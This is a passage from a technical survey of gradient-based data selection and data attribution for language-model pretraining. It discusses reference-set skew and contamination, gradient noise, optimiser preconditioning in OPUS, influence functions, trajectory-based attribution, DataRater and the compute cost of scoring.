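A balanced reference set does not guarantee a balanced selection of text. Fan and Jaggi tested this with a 12-layer model trained on Chinese, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish text from FineWeb2, a multilingual counterpart of FineWeb. Their reference set contained exam-style questions from the Global-MMLU and INCLUDE benchmarks, balanced across the six languages.

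At a window of 16, about 80% of the selected tokens were Chinese, far above the language's natural share. Fan and Jaggi give that share as 50.1%, although their token counts for the six languages work out at 39%. Held-out losses improved in Chinese and worsened in the other five languages. The run clearly overfitted to the target. The average loss on held-out benchmark questions fell for the first five billion tokens, then rose until it was only slightly lower than with uniform sampling (3.500 against 3.526). The loss on ordinary multilingual text rose from 2.879 to 3.390.

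Averaging the reference gradients is one possible cause. If Chinese questions produce larger gradients than German ones, they dominate the mean even when there are equally many of each. Fan and Jaggi don't report testing this. The scoring method also matters, because embedding similarity with the same reference set had the opposite skew, selecting only 17.6% Chinese data.

*ClusterUCB* (2025), a method for fine-tuning, combines scores differently. It rescales gradients to equal length, averages a candidate's scores within each subtask of the reference set, and keeps the highest average. If each language were a subtask, a German page could qualify by helping with German alone. However, any harm the page did to the other five languages would not count against it, and nobody has shown that this rule would have prevented the drift to Chinese.

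A reference set of 256 highly rated web pages worked better. Selection then took 25% to 30% of its tokens from Chinese and around 20% each from Spanish and German. The benchmark loss fell to 3.244, and accuracy on INCLUDE rose from 27.43% to 29.91%. Global-MMLU moved only from 25.91% to 26.54%, on four-choice questions where guessing scores 25%. The loss on ordinary multilingual text again rose, to 3.124. (Fan and Jaggi's text describes this loss as falling, but their table of results has it rising.)

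In a further run, they supplied the six languages in equal amounts and combined the benchmark questions with the highly rated pages. The Chinese share still rose from 15.4% to 31.5% during training. The benchmark loss was 3.185, compared with 3.443 for uniform sampling from the same balanced data, so performance on the target can improve despite some drift between languages.

### Inherited preferences and leaked tests

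These experiments define high-quality text as text that a classifier rates highly. With the FineWeb-Edu reference set, science and academic pages made up 17% to 41% of the selected text. A developer who wanted a model to write fiction would have little reason to accept that definition, and a gradient score can't show whether it suits their purpose.

A reference set can also end up with the wrong contents by accident. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) was meant to steer pretraining towards a mixture of Wikipedia and books, but both sources of books failed to load, so the final target was 10,000 chunks of English Wikipedia. The paper discloses the failure, but a similar one, or tampering by an attacker, could easily go unnoticed because selection runs normally even with the wrong target.

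The reference set can also be contaminated by test data if it includes test questions or pages later used for evaluation. Fan and Jaggi began with 33,256 highly rated FineWeb-Edu pages and removed 2,833 whose text or address matched a page in the held-out FineWeb data. For INCLUDE, they used half of the official test questions as reference data and evaluated on the other half, separating the two by question stem. This avoids direct leakage, but the evaluation no longer tests the model on wholly unfamiliar material.

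Benchmark questions can also leak in through the training corpus. A web page that reproduces them should have a gradient close to the benchmark's, so selection would tend to favour it. Bench-Proxy's retrieval step would also tend to put such a page into the reference pool. Cleaning the reference set doesn't remove copies from the candidate data, so the training corpus needs its own check. Fan and Jaggi state that their corpus contains none of the evaluation data.

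Results on tests outside the target help avoid mistaking either effect for general improvement. Wang and colleagues evaluated OPUS on six benchmarks that were not used to build Bench-Proxy. OPUS averaged 40.07%, against 38.09% for random selection, so the gain extended beyond the tests used to build the reference set.

### Noise in the reference gradient

Even a well-chosen reference set gives only an estimate of the gradient that developers want, which is the average over all text of the trusted kind. Write $\mu$ for that true average and $e$ for the error in the estimate. The score of example $i$ is then

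$$g_i \cdot (\mu + e) = g_i \cdot \mu + g_i \cdot e$$

The last term is random and differs from one candidate to the next, so it can give a page of spam a higher score than a useful page. Averaging over more reference text makes this term smaller. If the estimate averages $K$ independent batches, the expected squared length of $e$ is $s^2/K$, where $s^2$ is its value for a single batch.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, measured how large this error can be. Using a saved model with 35 million parameters, they made two independent estimates of the gradient on text derived from Wikipedia. To measure the alignment of two gradients, they rescaled both as the Adam optimiser would, then divided their inner product by the squared length of the target gradient.

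With perfect estimates, the alignment of the target with itself would be 1. With noisy ones, the two errors are independent and cancel on average in the inner product, which leaves $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. In the squared length, the error multiplies itself and does not cancel. The expected self-alignment is therefore roughly

$$\text{self}(K) \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + s^2/K} = \frac{1}{1 + c/K}, \qquad c = \frac{s^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

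Here $c$ is the ratio of noise to signal in one batch, and the measurements fit a value of about 19.5. The same noise also weakens the measured alignment between the target and other data, in this case FineWeb. Dividing by the self-alignment largely corrects for it:

| Batches averaged ($K$) | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target with itself | 0.059 | 0.320 | 0.624 | 0.770 | 0.868 |
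| FineWeb with target | 0.025 | 0.124 | 0.222 | 0.278 | 0.298 |
| FineWeb with target, corrected | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

A developer who used a single batch would conclude that FineWeb has almost nothing in common with the target. The uncorrected figure rises twelvefold as $K$ grows, while the corrected figure changes far less. The formula gives about 176 batches for a self-alignment of 0.9. This estimate doesn't apply to other training runs, because $c$ depends on the model, the data and the batch size.

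The correction is useful for comparing whole corpora, but it cannot improve the ranking of documents within a training step. All the candidates in a step are scored against the same noisy reference gradient, and dividing their scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Improving the ranking requires a better estimate of that gradient, which is a reason to be cautious about tiny reference sets. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, 15 clean images were nearly enough, but all the mislabeled images there were assigned to the same class.

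An error in the reference gradient affects every candidate's score, while an error in one candidate's gradient affects only that candidate's score, which suggests spending more computation on each reference example than on each candidate. *GradAlign* (2026), which selects problems for reinforcement learning, samples more answers for each reference problem than for each training problem, on the grounds that precision matters less for the candidates.

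Rescaling by the optimiser made the noise much worse in Wang and Kanamori's measurements. Without rescaling, two single-batch estimates of the target gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.41, and two eight-batch estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.85. By the same formula, $c$ is about 1.4 without rescaling, compared with 19.5 with it.

### Stale reference gradients

A reference gradient also goes out of date as the parameters change. Wang and colleagues recompute theirs at each step from eight sequences, so it is current but noisy. Fan and Jaggi run the whole reference set through the model every 200 steps and reuse the result in between. Their estimate is less noisy but can be up to 200 steps old. In 200 steps, the smaller English model trains on about 26 million tokens and the larger one on about 105 million.

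The effect of age depends partly on whether a method uses the scores themselves or only their order. Wang and Kanamori compared two families of artificially modified corpora at four saved states of a model. The direction of the differences within each family stayed the same, but the alignment values shifted and sometimes became negative. At a fifth state, from a model trained only on FineWeb, the differences remained clear in one family but fell below the measurement noise in the other. Rankings therefore seem to stay valid longer than raw scores, though not in every case. These comparisons were between corpora, and the order of individual documents may well be less stable.

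Fine-tuning experiments measure the harm from stale information more directly, although the stale information in them is the stored gradient features used for selection. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, reusing those features made selection 3.37 times as efficient, and 86% to 94% of the chosen examples were the same as with full recomputation. Accuracy was still 4.3 percentage points lower on GSM8K and 2.0 points lower on ASDiv, another set of arithmetic problems, but it remained well above the accuracy from random selection.

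According to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), scores computed once at the start correlate less and less with the actual fall in loss as training continues, which has led some researchers to rescore and reselect the data during training. *ClusterUCB* contrasts this with LESS, an earlier method that first trains a model on a random subset, saves it at several points and adds up the scores from all of them. LESS selects data only once. Its scores cover several stages of the trial run, but not the later training of the model on the selected data.

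## Accounting for the optimiser and for later training steps

The alignment score predicts how one plain gradient step would change the reference loss. But most language models are trained with optimisers such as AdamW or Muon, which reshape the gradient before updating the parameters, and thousands of further steps usually follow. Both the optimiser and the later steps can change which examples deserve the most weight.

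### How an optimiser changes the ranking

AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, it changes the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

where $m$ is the average gradient (the momentum), $v$ is the average squared gradient and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Where recent gradients have been large, the optimiser scales a new gradient down. Where they have been small, it scales the new gradient up.

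Write $P$ for this rescaling, the preconditioner. An example with gradient $g_i$ then moves the parameters by $-\alpha P g_i$ instead of $-\alpha g_i$, and the one-step approximation becomes

$$R(\theta') - R(\theta) \approx -\alpha\, g_{\text{ref}} \cdot (P g_i)$$

The preconditioned score is the inner product on the right. Only the example's gradient needs rescaling, because the reference gradient is the slope of the reference loss, which does not depend on the optimiser.

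A two-parameter example shows how much this can matter. Suppose $\sqrt{v}$ is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, so $P$ divides the first entry of a gradient by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The reference gradient is $(2, 1)$.

| Example | Gradient | Raw score | Rescaled gradient | Preconditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −1) | 5 | (0.3, −1) | −0.4 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 2 | (0.05, 1) | 1.1 |

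Training on A with AdamW would raise the reference loss, even though A's raw score is more than twice B's. A's high score came from the first parameter, which AdamW hardly moves.

Muon works on whole weight matrices. A gradient matrix can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, so two directions that differ a hundredfold in the gradient end up about equally strong in the update. Rescaling parameters one at a time cannot reproduce this, because every entry of the update depends on the whole matrix.

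### The scoring rule in OPUS

Strictly speaking, a single example has no update of its own under either optimiser. In AdamW, the gradients of the chosen batch feed into $v$, so the scale applied to one example depends on the others in the batch. OPUS, which Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, avoids this dependence by freezing the optimiser's state while it scores candidates.

For AdamW, the software uses $v$ from the previous step. The old momentum and the weight decay (a slight shrinking of all parameters at each step) then shift the model by the same amount whichever examples are selected, so they don't affect the ranking. For Muon, the equalising operation is a polynomial in the gradient matrix. The software builds that polynomial once per step, from a direction it already has, and applies the resulting matrix to every candidate.

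Freezing works well when the new batch resembles recent ones. In these runs AdamW gave the latest squared gradient a weight of only 5% in $v$. But if the batch's gradient for some parameter were ten times its usual size, $v$ would grow about sixfold, and the real step would be roughly 2.5 times smaller than the frozen score assumes. The approximation therefore overstates the effect of unusually large gradients, which garbled text may well produce.

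The full rule also penalises repetition. Once the software has picked some examples, their combined update $G$ should already lower the reference loss in certain directions, and a near-copy of them adds less. With $u_i = P g_i$ for the rescaled gradient, the score is

$$\alpha\,(u_i \cdot g_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha^2\,(u_i \cdot G)$$

An exact second term would include the curvature of the reference loss, but Wang and colleagues assume that the loss curves equally in every direction. This simplification is odd because their method relies on differences in scale between parameters. OPUS then samples its batch at random, with higher-scoring examples more likely to be chosen.

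Preconditioning adds noise, as Wang and Kanamori's measurements showed. They rescaled both gradients in each comparison, whereas OPUS rescales only one, so preconditioning may add less noise in OPUS, although its small reference batches also add some.

### What OPUS gained

The main tests used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), trained from scratch on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb, with OPUS keeping half of the candidates at each step. To save time, OPUS scored each sequence on 512 tokens, about 2% of each 24,576-token sequence for the Large model and 8% of each 6,144-token sequence for XL.

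Wang and colleagues compared OPUS with random selection, five filters that score the corpus once before training, and a rule that picks the sequences with the highest loss. They also tested GREATS, which makes the same kind of one-step estimate as OPUS but from raw gradients. The table gives average percentage accuracy over ten benchmarks. The last column shows random selection with twice as much training.

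| Model and optimiser | Random | GREATS | Best of the five filters | OPUS | Random, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Muon | 39.72 | 39.41 | 40.20 | 40.25 | 40.13 |
| XL, Muon | 40.29 | 39.23 | 40.74 | 41.75 | 41.29 |
| Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 39.67 | 40.38 | 41.43 | 39.60 |
| XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 39.25 | 40.43 | 41.01 | 41.29 |

Among the methods that used 30 billion tokens, OPUS came first in all four settings and beat random selection by an average of 1.2 points. The result for GPT-2 Large with AdamW is the most convincing, since nine of the ten benchmarks improved. The 1.46-point gain for GPT-2 XL with Muon is much weaker than it looks, because about 1.15 points come from a single benchmark, the pronoun test WSC.

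GREATS did worse than random selection in three of the four settings, as one would expect if raw gradients misrank examples. This doesn't prove that they do, because GREATS and OPUS differ in other ways too. The published ablations vary the sampling rule, the reference set, the size of the candidate pool and the compression of the gradients, but never the preconditioner alone. A variant of OPUS that took the highest-scoring examples is closer to GREATS. On XL with Muon it reached 40.49%, 1.3 points above GREATS but only 0.2 above random selection.

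Wang and colleagues put OPUS at a disadvantage on FineWeb-Edu by having it choose from pages rated 3 out of 5, while the other methods trained on pages rated 4 or 5. For XL with Muon, OPUS still averaged 44.99%, against 42.27% for the best other method, though WSC again accounted for two thirds of the gap. OPUS also needed 17 billion tokens to match the held-out loss that random selection reached after 60 billion. Training on pages rated 3 may have helped OPUS on this measure. Those pages hold 120 of the corpus's 200 billion tokens, so a held-out sample with the same mix as the corpus would look more like the pages OPUS trained on.

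In a last test, Wang and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen3-8B-Base, an already trained model with eight billion parameters, on a 3-billion-token science corpus called SciencePedia. After training on 0.5 billion tokens selected by OPUS, the model did better on two sets of science benchmarks than one trained on all 3 billion. They describe this as a sixfold gain in data efficiency. But they also report that OPUS had already reached its best results by 0.5 billion tokens, so extra text seems to have helped this model little, and the ratio may not carry over to training from scratch. Scoring added 4.7% to the compute in the GPT-2 XL runs.

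### From one step to a finished model

Developers care more about the finished model than about the next training step. The classical way to estimate an example's effect on the finished model is the influence function, which comes from robust statistics.

Suppose training has reached the minimum of $J$, the average loss over $N$ examples. At that point, $\theta^*$, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Now reduce the weight of example $i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$. Its pull on the parameters weakens, and the minimum moves to the point where the gradient of $J$ equals $\epsilon g_i$. Close to $\theta^*$, a displacement $\Delta\theta$ produces a gradient of $H \Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. So

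$$H \Delta\theta = \epsilon\, g_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta\theta = \epsilon\, H^{-1} g_i$$

Removing the example altogether corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$. Multiplying the displacement by the slope of the reference loss gives the influence formula:

$$\text{change in reference loss on removal} \approx \frac{1}{N}\; g_{\text{ref}} \cdot H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the pull the example exerted on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a distance moved. The distance is short in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold the parameters in place, and long where the loss is flat. The reference gradient then measures how much that movement affects the loss on the reference set. A positive result means that the example was helping to reduce that loss.

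Consider a toy model with one parameter, a guess, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a loss of half the squared error. The best guess is the mean, 4. There, the number 10 has a gradient of $4 - 10 = -6$, and the curvature is 1. With four examples, the formula predicts that removing the 10 will move the guess by $-6/4 = -1.5$, to 2.5. The true mean of the other three is 2. The prediction falls short because the formula assumes a small change, and removing one example in four is a large one. With a million examples, the error nearly disappears.

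The inverse Hessian rescales gradients in much the same way as the optimiser's preconditioner. If the loss had a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, examples A and B from the table above would again score −0.4 and 1.1 (before division by $N$). However, AdamW's scaling depends on the size of recent gradients, while the Hessian depends on the curvature of the loss.

### Three substitutes for the Hessian

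For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the Hessian has more than $2 \times 10^{18}$ entries, and nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare three substitutes on GPT-2-type models:

| Method | What replaces the Hessian | Extra preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing (the identity matrix) | None |
| TrackStar | A matrix of how the entries of compressed gradients vary together | One pass over the training gradients |
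| K-FAC | A pair of small matrices for each layer | One pass over the training gradients |

Gradient similarity, which follows an earlier method called TracIn, is essentially the alignment score computed on the trained model. TrackStar builds its matrix from the gradients of both the training texts and the queries (the texts whose loss is being explained). Dividing by that matrix reduces the influence of directions that many texts share. K-FAC is in theory the most faithful of the three. A layer with 1,600 inputs and 1,600 outputs has 2.56 million weights, so its exact block of the Hessian has about 6.6 trillion entries. K-FAC approximates that block with one 1,600-by-1,600 matrix for the inputs and another for the error signals, about 5 million entries in total.

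Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients for all three methods and rescaled them to unit length, so that a few texts with very large gradients could not dominate the scores. They also tried a refinement of K-FAC that takes another pass over the training data, but found no clear improvement. The top-scoring texts did not always contain what the model had learned, and how often they did varied with the method, the model's size and the kind of knowledge.

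### What the formula really estimates

The derivation assumed that training had reached a true minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Large networks satisfy neither condition, because developers usually stop training before the gradients cancel, and the loss is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. The formula divides by zero where the curvature is zero, and the sign of the effect flips where the curvature is negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the classical formula is undefined under these conditions.

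In practice, researchers replace $H$ with the related Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature for the usual losses. They also use damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this combination. With these changes the formula always gives a result, but it no longer estimates what retraining without the example would do.

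Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the result of retraining without one example depends heavily on chance, such as the order of the data. In a corpus of billions of pages, removing one page could easily have a smaller effect than changing the random seed. Removing examples one at a time also misses their combined effect. If a fact appears on a hundred pages, deleting any one of them may change nothing.

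Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between the formula and true retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a move from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- Retraining also continues unfinished learning on all the other examples.
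- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software solves the equations only approximately.

The first three parts dominated in every network they tested, including a small language model. Bae and colleagues argue that these aren't really errors, because they reflect a difference in the question. They define a new target, the proximal Bregman response function, which the damped formula does approximate. Starting from the trained parameters $\theta_s$, it finds the $\theta$ that minimises

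$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j D_j(\theta, \theta_s) \;-\; \epsilon\, f_i(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how far the model's predictions on the training examples have changed. The second rewards a higher loss on example $i$, and the third penalises distance from the old parameters. The target is the model that results from unlearning one example while changing everything else as little as possible.

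The table shows how well the formula's predictions correlated with three versions of the truth, for five networks trained on images of handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
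| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples, one at a time, so the figures in the first two columns are rough. But they differ from the last column by far too much for sampling noise to explain.

Bae and colleagues say that the new target suffices for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which seems right, since a wrong label should stand out under either definition. Filtering a corpus is harder because it requires predicting how a different model, trained without a large part of the data, would turn out. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation rises sharply as they remove more examples, and a filter that discards half of its candidates is far outside the range where the formula works best. Estimating the influence of groups of examples is still an open research problem. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) studies this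 problem, using a group version of Bae and colleagues' target as its ground truth.

### Following the path of training

A third approach drops the assumption of a minimum and follows an example's effect through the steps that training actually took. Suppose example $i$ had been missing from the update at step $t$. The parameters would have differed slightly afterwards, and each later step would have changed that difference. For plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, the predicted change in the reference loss after the last step, $T$, is

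$$\alpha\; g_{\text{ref}}(\theta_T) \cdot (I - \alpha H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \alpha H_{t+1})\; g_i(\theta_t)$$

where $H_s$ is the Hessian of the batch at step $s$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each bracket is one later step. In a direction with curvature $h$, it multiplies the difference by $1 - \alpha h$.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, that factor is 0.9, and later training corrects all but 0.5% of the difference after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, the factor is 0.999, and 95% remains. The inverse Hessian follows from the same arithmetic. If the example is missing from every step of a long run, the remaining differences add up to $\alpha(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots) = 1$ in the steep direction and to 100 in the flat one, which are the inverses of the two curvatures. The influence function is the limit of this process over infinitely many steps, while the alignment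 score covers a single step.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such path estimates are. They compared the estimates with the actual effect of removing an example from one update and repeating the rest of the run with the same batches in the same order, which eliminates most of the randomness of retraining. They found that the largest avoidable error came from the optimiser, because existing methods assumed plain gradient steps even for models trained with AdamW.

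Their correction, AdamW-influence, tracks an example's effect through the parameters and both running averages, without holding any of them fixed. This matters partly because momentum spreads a gradient over many steps. With OPUS's AdamW settings, only 20% of an example's gradient enters the update immediately. The rest enters later, when $v$ may have changed. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates tested for each model.

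| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain gradient steps assumed | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
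| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every row. The largest relative gain was sixfold, but both methods were nearly useless in that row. For the two language models, matching the optimiser roughly doubled the correlation in most cases.

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. According to Deng and colleagues, a higher learning rate makes each step longer, which worsens the approximation at every step, and these errors accumulate over the steps that remain. Close to the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly, even at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. On the digit networks, the formula's ranking of the errors had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true ranking.

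In the OPUS experiments, GPT-2 XL was trained with an AdamW learning rate of 0.002, 20 times the highest rate in the GPT-2 row above. None of these papers tests path estimates on a language model at that rate, but the trend suggests that the estimates would be poor over the thousands of steps in a long pretraining run.

### Short-horizon bias

If estimates of how data affects the model over many training steps are unreliable, an alternative is to estimate its effect over only the next few steps. However, the data that helps most over those steps may not help most by the end of training.

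Suppose training on page C would improve the reference loss by 3 units through the steep direction, and training on page D would improve it by 2 units through the flat one. C gets the higher one-step score. But by the arithmetic of the previous section, C's contribution shrinks to about 0.015 units after fifty more steps, while D's is still 1.9, if the reference gradient stays the same. C's contribution shrinks because the model would soon have learned the same thing from other pages.

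Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, demonstrated this kind of bias in the choice of learning rates. They tuned the rate to give the lowest loss after a short stretch of training, and compared it with the best rate for the whole run. A lower rate reduces the jitter from random batches, which lowers the loss quickly, but it slows progress in directions where the loss surface is flat. The rate tuned on the short stretch was too small by several orders of magnitude, even when the stretch was 100 steps long. They did not study data weights, so their result shows that the bias can be severe, but not how severe it is for data selection.

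To select data, Deng and colleagues estimate how much a candidate will have helped $K$ steps later, where $K = 0$ gives the one-step score in GREATS. A longer horizon accounts for more of the later training but adds approximation error, so the best $K$ should be intermediate and grow as the learning rate falls. When they tested horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps on handwritten digits, the best was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. They didn't include $K = 0$ in this test, so it doesn't show how much looking ahead adds to a one-step score.

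Deng and colleagues ran four selection experiments, two with image classifiers and two fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B. In all four, choosing data during training with a short horizon did at least as well as choosing it afterwards with scores that covered a complete run, and matching the score to AdamW improved selection. They advise tuning the horizon together with the learning rate, and expect full-run scores to stay competitive when training is short or the learning rate is low. They did not test selection in pretraining from scratch.

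### Learning a scorer through training steps

Meta-gradients can also account for several training steps, without a formula for each example's effect. The software trains a model for several steps on weighted data, computes the reference loss, and differentiates it back through those steps to find how the weights should have been different. With one step, this reduces to the method of Ren and colleagues. With two, the effect of each example in the first step includes one of the $(I - \alpha H)$ factors from the path formula.

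Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, used meta-gradients at Google DeepMind to train a scorer for pretraining text. The scorer is a transformer with 50 million parameters that reads a sequence and outputs one number. Meta-Weight-Net also learned a weighting function, but from an example's loss alone. DataRater sees the text itself, so it can treat a rare but useful page differently from garbled text that has the same loss. Training the scorer involves a second language model, the inner model:

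1. The scorer rates every sequence in a batch, and a softmax function turns the ratings into positive weights that sum to one.
2. The inner model takes a training step on the weighted batch.
3. The software repeats both steps with a new batch.
4. It computes the inner model's loss on held-out text.
5. It differentiates that loss back through the two training steps, which gives the effect of each of the scorer's parameters.
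6. It adjusts the scorer to lower the held-out loss, and the inner model carries on training from where it was.

DataRater trained eight inner models of 400 million parameters each in parallel and restarted them periodically, so that the scorer learned from models at different stages of training. The held-out text came from the same corpus as the training text, not from a hand-picked reference set, so DataRater learned which parts of a corpus help a model learn that corpus faster.

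The trained scorer works as a filter. It rates the examples in a large batch, and the model trains on all but the lowest-rated share, with equal weights. Calian and colleagues found the best share to discard by trying five values on small models. It was 75% for the Pile (a corpus with little filtering), 50% for a lightly cleaned version of the web corpus C4, and 10% for the standard, heavily cleaned C4. The same shares were also best for larger models.

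They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The table shows the loss on held-out text from each corpus, before and after filtering, and the largest model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages.

| Corpus | 50 million parameters | 150 million | 400 million | 1 billion | HellaSwag, 1 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 3.17 → 2.94 | 2.69 → 2.52 | 2.36 → 2.27 | 2.08 → 2.03 | 41.47 → 46.15 |
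| C4, lightly cleaned | 2.93 → 2.69 | 2.44 → 2.22 | 2.04 → 1.91 | 1.64 → 1.59 | 34.97 → 36.90 |
| C4, standard | 3.65 → 3.62 | 3.20 → 3.18 | 2.92 → 2.91 | 2.64 → 2.63 | 50.32 → 50.81 |

Filtering improved 73 of 84 results across all corpora, model sizes and tests, and most of the exceptions were on standard C4, where there was little left to remove. That fits Fan and Jaggi's finding that an even sample of FineWeb, another cleaned corpus, made a useless reference set. On the Pile, filtering's advantage in loss shrank from 0.23 to 0.05 as the models grew, but its advantage on HellaSwag rose from 0.5 points to 4.7, so it is unclear whether filtering matters less for larger models.

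Two training steps is a very short horizon. Calian and colleagues also tried one, four and eight, and found that two steps performed much the same as more. This doesn't rule out short-horizon bias, since Wu and colleagues still found a strong bias at 100 steps. The table is better evidence that the benefit lasts, because those models were trained to the end (48,000 steps for the largest) and still showed it. A scorer trained over a longer horizon might do better, but nobody has shown this.

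The standard scorer also gives a page the same rating regardless of what the model has already learned. In a side experiment, Calian and colleagues gave the scorer information about the state of the inner model, and the mix of data it rated highly changed as training progressed. Their main results don't use this version.

For models with a billion parameters, filtering saved up to 46.6% of the compute needed to match the unfiltered model, after subtracting the compute used to run the scorer. The savings were substantial for the Pile and lightly cleaned C4, but on standard C4 some of the filtered models never matched the unfiltered model, so no saving could be calculated. These figures exclude the compute used to train the scorer, which was about 58.4% of the compute for a single billion-parameter model. A developer who trained only one model of that size would therefore use more compute overall,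 even with the largest saving. Filtering would save compute overall only if the developer reused the scorer for a second model or for a larger one.

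## The cost of scoring at pretraining scale

DataRater's scorer can be reused, but a method that scores candidates with the current model's gradients has to keep scoring throughout training. Without shortcuts, this scoring takes more compute than the training itself.

### Direct scoring

A gradient stored at 16 bits takes two bytes per parameter, so one gradient of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, takes about 3 GB. OPUS compares 32 candidates at a time in its GPT-2 runs. Storing a separate gradient for each candidate would take about 96 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold even without the model.

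Scoring examples by their gradients can roughly triple the compute needed for training. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so if a forward pass on one example takes one unit, training on that example takes three. To keep one example out of two, the software runs forward and backward passes on both, which takes six units, and then trains on the chosen one, which takes another three. The total is nine units, compared with three for training on one example without scoring.

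This calculation assumes that the software scores candidates at full length and reuses nothing from the scoring passes. If it could reuse the chosen example's gradient for training, the total would fall to six units. Without reuse, a candidate window of 16 multiplies the compute by 17, and the reference gradient adds more. Wang and colleagues timed a direct implementation on GPT-2 XL, and it took about 3.5 times as long as random sampling.

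### The ghost inner product

The memory problem has a neat solution, because a score needs only the inner product of two gradients and not the gradients themselves.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in linear layers, each of which multiplies an input vector by a matrix of weights. For each token $t$ of example $i$, the forward pass produces the layer's input $a_{i,t}$. The backward pass produces $\delta_{i,t}$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient of the weights is then a sum of outer products, one per token:

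$$G_i = \sum_t \delta_{i,t}\, a_{i,t}^{\top}$$

(The outer product of two vectors is the matrix of all products of an entry of one with an entry of the other.) The inner product with the gradient of a reference example $j$ rearranges into

$$G_i \cdot G_j = \sum_t \sum_s (\delta_{i,t} \cdot \delta_{j,s})\,(a_{i,t} \cdot a_{j,s})$$

Every term on the right-hand side comes from ordinary forward and backward passes. Summing over the layers gives the full alignment score without building either gradient, hence the name "ghost".

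Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and each example is one token long. Example $i$ has $a = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (3, 1)$, so its gradient has the rows $(3, 6)$ and $(1, 2)$. Example $j$ has $a = (2, 1)$ and $\delta = (1, 1)$, so both rows of its gradient are $(2, 1)$. Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the products gives $6 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 16$. The ghost formula multiplies the dot product of the $a$ vectors by the dot product of the $\delta$ vectors, which also gives $4 \times 4 = 16$. In a layer with 1,600 inputs and 1,600 outputs, the formula uses 3,200 numbers per token instead of 2.56 million.

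Jiachen Wang and others brought the technique to language-model data selection in 2024 with GREATS. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) relates it to "ghost clipping", a similar technique from differential privacy, and notes that each type of layer needs its own version. In an embedding layer, for instance, a pair of tokens contributes only if both are the same token.

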